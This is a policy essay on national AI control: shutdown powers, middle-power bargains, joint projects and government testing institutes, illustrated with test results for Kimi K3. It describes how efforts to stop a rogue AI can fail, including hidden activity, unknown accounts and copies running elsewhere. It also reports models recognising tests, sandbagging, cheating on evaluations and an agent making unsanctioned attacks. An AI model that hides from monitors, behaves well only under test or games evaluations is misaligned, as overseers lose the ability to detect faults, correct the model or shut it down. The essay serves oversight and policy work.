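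The amendment would require data centre operators to prepare by installing the equipment needed to carry out an order, providing a secure channel for receiving it and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If the government enforced the rules, for instance by closing a building, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

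Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The article adds that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a kill switch would do little to protect people from superintelligence built in the United States.

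The government is right about systems that run abroad, since a British minister can't turn off an AI agent in Virginia that attacks British hospitals. But the government's reply doesn't explain why a minister should lack the power to stop an agent that attacks them from a data centre in Slough. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A domestic shutdown power would be one way to step in.

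*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control in the United States tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. The paper also shows that legal power isn't enough, because each of the six increasingly drastic ways it describes to stop such a system can fail.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
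|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the organisation using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
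| Force network companies to disconnect the building | Network companies | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal powers |
| Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup generators start, or the agent uses computers abroad |

National territory matters most for the last three steps. A court can order an unwilling operator to shut down, but that takes time. Cutting grid power may not work, since on-site backup kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Sobel's amendment does more to address this by requiring equipment and exercises. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September showed that these are necessary.

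The dangerous system must also be in the country, and officials must be able to find it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it can be done in many more places, including smaller and less visible ones. Colgan and colleagues add that shutting down computers is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to others faster than officials can detect it and order a shutdown. The power to order a shutdown is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on machines that someone has identified, and it is easier to use if the data centre's other customers can move elsewhere.

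### Access in exchange for safety

A country that can't build a frontier model may still have something to offer one that can. Stanford's programme describes a possible bargain in which the United States would guarantee a country access to frontier AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security. The country might promise, for example, to protect the weights of models in its data centres, report incidents and ensure that people can halt AI agents. The deal would make the country less vulnerable to the United States cutting off its access, while reducing the risk to the United States from careless users abroad.

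The programme sees three obstacles to this bargain. Many governments don't trust the United States to keep its side, and the order against Anthropic's models in June probably made that worse. The bargain works best for countries with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy, and it is unclear what others could offer. Finally, safety commitments have little appeal where catastrophic risk is already a low priority.

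Bargaining power can also run out. The programme warns that a country may be able to threaten or use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. A government that uses its control of a rare mineral to secure cheap access to models may have no leverage left to ask for safety. The bargain helps human control only if the government demands safety, and Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that it should.

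Leicht argues that people who work on AI safety have wasted their influence in middle powers by trying to change what American and Chinese developers do through them. He thinks the United States won't let another country dictate its AI policy and will help its companies avoid European rules that become burdensome. He adds that a safety movement loses credibility at home when it asks a government to sacrifice its own interests for the world. For example, he says many safety advocates have hesitated to support more computing power and frontier models in Europe because this might add another competitor to the race.

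Leicht would start from the national interest. A middle power can't prevent the misuse of foreign models through regulation, so it has a strong reason to pay for defences against cyberattacks and other threats. It also needs a plan for its economy, because AI may move income from its workers to American companies, which it can't tax as Washington can. Leicht adds that frightened middle powers could destabilise the world, for instance by cutting off parts of the chip supply chain. He accepts that a stronger group of middle powers might one day influence AI development after all.

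This is good political advice, since a finance minister is more likely to fund hospital cyber defences than a campaign to restrain AI companies in California. But most of Leicht's programme helps countries withstand what AI does. It wouldn't make a frontier model easier to correct, and reducing the danger of an uncorrectable one would still depend on the countries he thinks can't be influenced. His argument is strongest where the same purchase supports both national and human control, as with the hospital's reserve model.

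Others want to use leverage to influence the models themselves. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that middle powers specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until others can't do without them. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* recommends keeping leverage through factories, robots, chips and, for those that have them, nuclear weapons. It advises against trying to build frontier models and says middle powers should instead try to ensure that any American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This safeguard would work only if the developer could reliably train the model to refuse, so a middle power that wants it has a direct interest in better alignment methods and in being able to check the result.

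### Can middle powers stop superintelligence together?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much more ambitious use of leverage, in which middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Middle powers that can't compete in the race might otherwise have to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". That strategy also depends on the superpower keeping control of its own AI.

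Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous research without accepting inspection, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and eventually with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Publishing each penalty in advance would show outsiders which limits not to cross, and acting together would spread any retaliation among the members.

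The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so countries could sign without giving up much before the group was large enough to matter. The European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than enough economic output but only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India or several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. A superpower could therefore keep the agreement from taking effect by offering a few of these countries a better deal.

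Leicht makes a similar objection. He praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks it is politically impossible because it has no way to back down and greatly rewards members that defect. Its designers admit that timing is critical. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and would bring total victory, it may accept even complete isolation for a while. At that point the plan relies on threats of force, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

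*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, starts with a coalition led by the United States and China rather than with middle powers. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Governments would check compliance partly by tracking AI chips. The designers of the middle-power plan would use inspection rules like MIRI's and add pressure to join. To apply that pressure, a middle power needs a market or a supply of goods that the superpowers would miss, and it must be willing to give up trade for the sake of safety. Neither plan requires it to own a frontier model.

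### Would a joint project replace the race or join it?

Middle powers could also pool their resources to build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese suppliers, who can cut them off or take their data, or avoid those suppliers' systems and fall behind economically and militarily.

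The blueprint's first argument for pooling is cost. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share one training run. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost over $20 billion. The partners would also share data and try to attract researchers. The blueprint finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some of them now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

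The obstacle for countries seeking independence in AI is their lack of computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7% as much AI computing power as the United States. Five planned European centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, would help, but the chips would mostly be American, so the US government could still stop or slow a joint project meant to make these countries independent.

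If the project succeeded, it would add a competitor at the frontier. It aims to reach the frontier and then stay there or even move ahead, and it has no plan to absorb or halt its rivals. It might replace its members' separate national programmes, but those are too far behind to affect the race much. Airbus, one of the blueprint's precedents, similarly combined European aircraft makers that had struggled separately and gave Boeing a much stronger rival.

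Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would have different aims from a private company, including trustworthiness, and needn't chase short-term profit. Other developers might copy its responsible practices to attract scarce researchers. That would strengthen human control, especially if the project published better ways of correcting models. But its members would be paying billions to escape dependency, and they might be reluctant to pause if that meant falling behind again. A binding rule for when to stop, agreed before the first large training run, would make the safety case more convincing. The members should also decide early whether to release the weights, which the blueprint leaves open, because nobody could recall them.

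Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project as one of four institutions in a single system. Each country would regulate its own largest training runs, starting with a risk assessment before training and eventually requiring permission to release the model. An International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor the national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. In the joint project, the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out frontier training together.

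Unlike the Oxford blueprint, Belfield's plan would remove competitors. If the partnership went well, the remaining private and national projects among the allies could join it, and chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time. This could end the commercial race among American companies, but not the race with China. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and wants the allies to keep a clear lead while seeking agreements with their adversaries. He expects a joint allied project to look less threatening than an American one, since it would be hard to get every ally to secretly support a surprise attack. But Beijing might just as easily see the project as the whole West combining against China.

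Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements from September 2024, before the United States had cut its allies off from a model. The allies would also gain only limited national control, because Belfield expects the American government to make the main decisions after informing or consulting them. They could complain or leave. An ally that joined would help reduce the number of competitors but would still depend on the United States.

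### Control by which people?

"Human control" can mean control by very few humans. A model that reliably accepts correction will accept it from whoever is in charge of it, including a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, and some of them have refused orders. Obedient AI agents could do much of the same work without refusing, so who gives the orders matters more as engineers get better at making AI controllable.

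Belfield ranks a national project worst on the risk of misuse, partly because it would concentrate power and a government could use it to undermine democracy. Concentrated power can also harm people in other countries. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their home economies. A Kenyan has no vote in the United States and no seat on an American company's board. If that company's AI takes over her country's industries while following its owner's instructions perfectly, it is under human control, but she has no share in that control. Supporters of AI sovereignty can fairly say that more people would have a share if more countries had their own AI capability.

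However, dividing power among states doesn't make any AI system correctable. If five countries each own a model that behaves well only during tests, none of their governments can trust its model. Dividing power also doesn't protect citizens from their own government, which may be the one most likely to use AI against them. The objection shows that a free society needs more than correctable AI, but it still needs correctable AI, because a society can't decide what its AI does if nobody can correct it.

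Countries can divide power over a correctable system at home and abroad. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would use the off switches that lawmakers want, what they would turn off and when. Under Sobel's amendment, a minister acts, Parliament debates the decision and a court can review how the government enforces it. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys.

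Forethought hopes for a superintelligence that would refuse to crush other countries. Such a refusal would protect people from a bad owner, but a model that can overrule its owner may also refuse a correction it needs. Engineers could try to train a model that declines certain orders but still lets people shut it down or retrain it. The owner could then retrain it to obey, unless retraining also required approval from someone the owner didn't control.

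## What can independent national evaluation achieve?

Independent evaluation lets a government find out what an AI model can do and how it behaves without owning the model or relying on its developer's claims. A good testing team supports both national control and human control. If British testers find that a foreign model hides its mistakes, British hospitals can refuse to use it, so Britain depends less on the supplier's assurances. Hospitals in other countries and the developer's own engineers can use the same finding. But testers can't correct a model or switch it off, and most can fully examine a foreign model only while its developer and the developer's government allow it.

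Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a model's origin is a poor guide to how to govern it, and that the capacity to evaluate models matters more. In July, American models attacked Hugging Face from an American company's network while officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

Testing a model is also much cheaper than building one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 in computing for two of Anthropic's models and $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Skilled staff cost far more, but AISI's whole annual budget, about £66 million in 2025, would not pay for training one leading model.

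### From access to a decision

Testers first need access to the model. The most basic kind is the online service that any customer can buy, which shows testers only the model's answers, with the developer's filters in place. A developer can also give them a pre-release version with the filters off, so they can measure what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. Testers who have the weights can also study the model's internal activity and find out how easily further training removes its refusals.

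They then choose tasks that represent the danger that worries them. AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four levels, from those a data analyst could attempt to those that usually require ten years of cybersecurity experience. Its "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks, test whether a model can combine such skills in a long attack. AISI acknowledges that its scores can't show whether a model that stalls halfway lacks a particular skill or is bad at keeping to a long plan.

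Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow and how much computing power each attempt can use. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. On the main cyber range, it ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) per run. In other work, AISI has found that raising such limits changes the measured capability. A failed test therefore shows only that the model didn't do the task within the limits set, not that it can't. Someone also has to read the records of what the model did, because AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

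The next step is to estimate the uncertainty. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that testers see nothing in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean attempts, they can be 95% confident that p is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 26% after 10 attempts, 7% after 41 and 1% after 300. Ruling out rare behaviour therefore takes very many tests, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

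Even when testing goes well, publication can be delayed. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that American government testers examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

Finally, someone with the power to act has to decide, preferably by a rule set before the test. Suppose a health service will let an AI agent order drugs only if fewer than one order in 100 is false. Its testers run 300 realistic orders and find no false ones, so the agent passes with about 95% confidence. But if the service places 50,000 orders a year, an agent just inside the limit would still place almost 500 false ones. The director might therefore let the agent order bandages by itself but require a pharmacist to approve every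 order for opioids.

### The July 2026 test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

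Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out at the launch that the weights were not yet public, so outsiders could not run the model on their own machines. The testers probably used the public paid service, but they did not name the host or mention any help from Moonshot. They reported that the "hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of their tests. Running a confidential test on someone else's server can also reveal its contents to the server's operator, which is a good reason to hold some tests back.

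They used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking control of the target. The other was AISI's main cyber range, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network described earlier.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Most capable American models |
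|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Most serious kind of break-in, out of 41 tasks | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the two best |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American average of 76%. Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing a single break-in because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

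With so few attempts, the true success rates could be quite different from these scores. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a plausible range of 2% to 40% for one success in ten, and 40% to 89% for seven in ten. The best American model is therefore very probably more reliable than Kimi K3, but this test is too small to show whether Kimi K3 succeeds rarely or quite often. Even its zero out of 41 would be unsurprising if its true success rate on similar tasks were 5%.

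The institutes also place models on a single scale of hacking ability, where 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position depends on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions come from more tasks in more areas of hacking. The institutes therefore give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. But all 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software, so Kimi K3's real position could be higher than its score if it is unusually weak at attacking browsers.

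Kimi K3's safeguards, as noted earlier, did not stop it from attempting attacks, and the testers ran the American models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The scores are therefore a fair comparison of the models' abilities, but a poor guide to what a criminal could get from each. A criminal would first have to get past the safeguards on the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards were little obstacle, and anyone with enough hardware can now run it unmonitored, so some criminals may find it more useful even though it is less capable. Testing all the models as customers receive them would have shown how large this effect is.

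The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defended it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately included a route by which an attack could succeed. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems autonomously when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights, and TechInformed reported that the company did so on schedule under its own licence. But the assessment gave defenders an early estimate of what was coming. In its own comparison, AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A hospital therefore has roughly 4 to 7 months to fix its systems before attackers can download models that hack as well as today's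 best closed ones.

The estimate soon proved useful. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new, better-protected ranges. So five months after Washington barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

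### Who can demand a test or stop a model?

The table compares the main government testing bodies. Its figures give only a rough idea of size, because they come from different years and some bodies rely on staff from other organisations.

| Body | Size and funding | Access to models | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | Voluntary agreements | None |
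| United States: CAISI | Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Voluntary agreements with five large developers | None, but its parent department controls exports |
| European Union: AI Office | Over 125 staff (2025), many working on other matters | Can demand it | The Commission can require a model's withdrawal and impose fines |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | A small team within a government IT agency | Voluntary | None |
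| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 | Voluntary | None, but the science ministry can investigate companies and order corrections |
| India: AI Safety Institute | A network of universities and other partners | Voluntary | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | A university centre that began with S$50 million in 2022 | Voluntary | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Voluntary | None |
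| France: INESIA | Coordinates four existing state bodies | Voluntary | None |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing research bodies | Through its members | None, but the internet regulator can require security assessments and suspend services |

The European Commission has the clearest powers, under the AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's online interface or for deeper access, including to source code.

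If the Commission has serious and well-supported concerns after a test, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Formally these are "requests", but a developer that ignores one, or refuses access, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

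These powers cover only the European market, so a developer could respond by leaving Europe. A recall also can't reach private copies of an open-weight model. But a developer that wants European customers can't simply turn the testers away.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also lets the government investigate companies and order corrections, but it caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Japan's government can investigate and advise companies, but its AI law contains no penalties.

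In the United States, CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agency can't compel any of them to submit a model, but the government can still get its way by asking. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its first such request before a launch. Officials now also approve the lists of organisations that get early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House calls participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement dispute that.

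Legal power and technical skill are therefore often held by different institutions. Britain probably has the most experienced team of government testers but can't make developers cooperate. The Commission can, but it has much less experience testing models. It could hire more engineers or appoint experienced testers from elsewhere, while Britain could pass a law requiring developers to cooperate.

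The British and American institutes, which both had "safety" in their names until 2025, have also changed their purpose somewhat. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes their move towards "security" and warns that secrecy may replace the usual expectations of debate and disclosure. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a bypass would help attackers. But a hospital in Nairobi learns nothing from a finding that the British institute keeps secret, so growing secrecy makes the institutes less helpful to other people who need to control the models.

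### What the international network does

Ten members set up an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India and China were not among them. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

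The network mainly develops common methods. In 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on international best practice. AISI has also made separate agreements with Germany and Australia.

For a small country, shared methods save a lot of work. Kenyan testers could translate a Singaporean test into Swahili and check whether a model's safeguards still held. But the network can't order a developer to submit a model, and its members can't share access they don't have.

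### Access that another government can withdraw

The wording of the American export order of June 2026 made no exception for foreign evaluators, so they risked losing access just as other foreign users did. The order also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the British government lobbied the White House for an exemption. Nobody has publicly said whether AISI's testers kept any access.

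AISI faced a more direct problem in September, when Anthropic for the first time released a model without letting AISI test it beforehand. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company at first gave the model only to American organisations.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said this was "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra earlier that month, so either the policy was not applied consistently or American officials had finished testing Astra first.

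According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the official reason was that American systems should be secure before partners received the models. That concern is reasonable, but Britain also has hospitals and power stations to protect. Once the models went on sale, British testers could use them like any other customer. By then they had missed the period when a developer can most easily fix a fault, and any chance to test without the filters before release. The UK government describes AISI's purpose as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

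By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision. Citing the Telegraph, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. American companies can now share their models with AISI early without angering the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). They are not required to do so. The September restriction was apparently a request and not a legal order, so Britain had no order to appeal against, and it would have none if the White House made a similar request in future.

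Testers who depend on a company's goodwill might also soften their findings, though AISI apparently didn't. On 28 September, while the American request still stood, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had already released Astra, and AISI had no power to make OpenAI withdraw it.

Chinese open-weight models present the opposite problem. AISI can test its own copy of Kimi K3 without permission, but no one can withdraw the model if it performs badly in the tests.

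### Models that recognise a test

Even full access doesn't guarantee a true result, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put the AI agent OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

A model that can recognise tests may look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real work, there is a 99.4% chance that it misbehaves at least once in 100 test tasks. Now suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.5% of test tasks, and there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that the testers see no misbehaviour in 100 tasks.

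Testers can make their tasks more like real work, or look for signs in the model's internal activity that it recognises a test. The second method requires more access to the model than the public service provides. AISI has also tried ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance, and it now tests the monitoring systems that developers use on their own models. Testing these systems is promising because a good monitor checks the model's behaviour during real work, where misbehaviour matters.

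### Testing one's own developers

A government that tests its own developers has the conflict of interest described earlier. It can choose easy tests, publish only the good results, or leave some developers out. In August 2026 the Trump administration was planning security reviews of advanced closed models before release, but not of open ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The open models that American companies such as Meta and Nvidia are developing would escape review, though so would those of China's Moonshot.

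A second country's testers can catch faults that the first country's testers miss. If two institutes each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But if they use the same tests and the model recognises those tests, the chance that both miss the fault may stay close to 30%. Institutes should therefore agree on how to measure and report results, so that others can compare them, but each should keep some tests that the others haven't seen.

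Allies may also share a bias. A reader in Beijing might suspect that American and British testers wanted Kimi K3 to look weak and unsafe. Chinese researchers can check part of the work themselves, because ExploitBench and the model's weights are public. They can't check the American models' scores the same way, because the public can't use those models with the safeguards off. An inspection by a neutral country, or one from each side, could check those scores if the developers agreed to it, as OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation in July.

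### Making access and action dependable

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access to frontier AI, mainly for cyber defence. A guarantee for testers could be narrower and easier to grant. The United States might promise that AISI will receive each new frontier model a fixed number of days before release, with the filters off, and that any export order will exempt AISI's staff. The US government would still have a reason to worry about leaks, so AISI would have to protect the models well. AISI's testing incident in July can't have eased that worry. In October, it described improvements to the security of its test environment.

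Britain offers useful testing in return. Its testers helped CAISI publish results on Kimi K3 within a week of the launch, and they may find faults that American testers miss. The American government is more likely to keep its promise if cutting Britain off would mean losing this work.

Other countries could make access to their markets depend on testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the United States let companies sell a model, whether American or Chinese, only if it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing would continue after release. This would work best for a large market that developers don't want to lose. It would keep an open-weight model that failed out of banks and hospitals that obey the law, though a criminal could still download it. Developers of open-weight models would have to submit the weights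 before publishing them.

Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to each result. A regulator might announce that it will delay any model that hides its actions from a monitor in more than a certain share of tests, whoever built it. Officials would then have to make any exception for a national champion in public.

Reports from real use could make up for some of the weaknesses of testing, since a model that behaves well only in tests may eventually be caught misbehaving in real use. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to tighten the rules requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Officials would receive such reports only after something had gone wrong, but AISI's testers could use these real cases to design their next tests.
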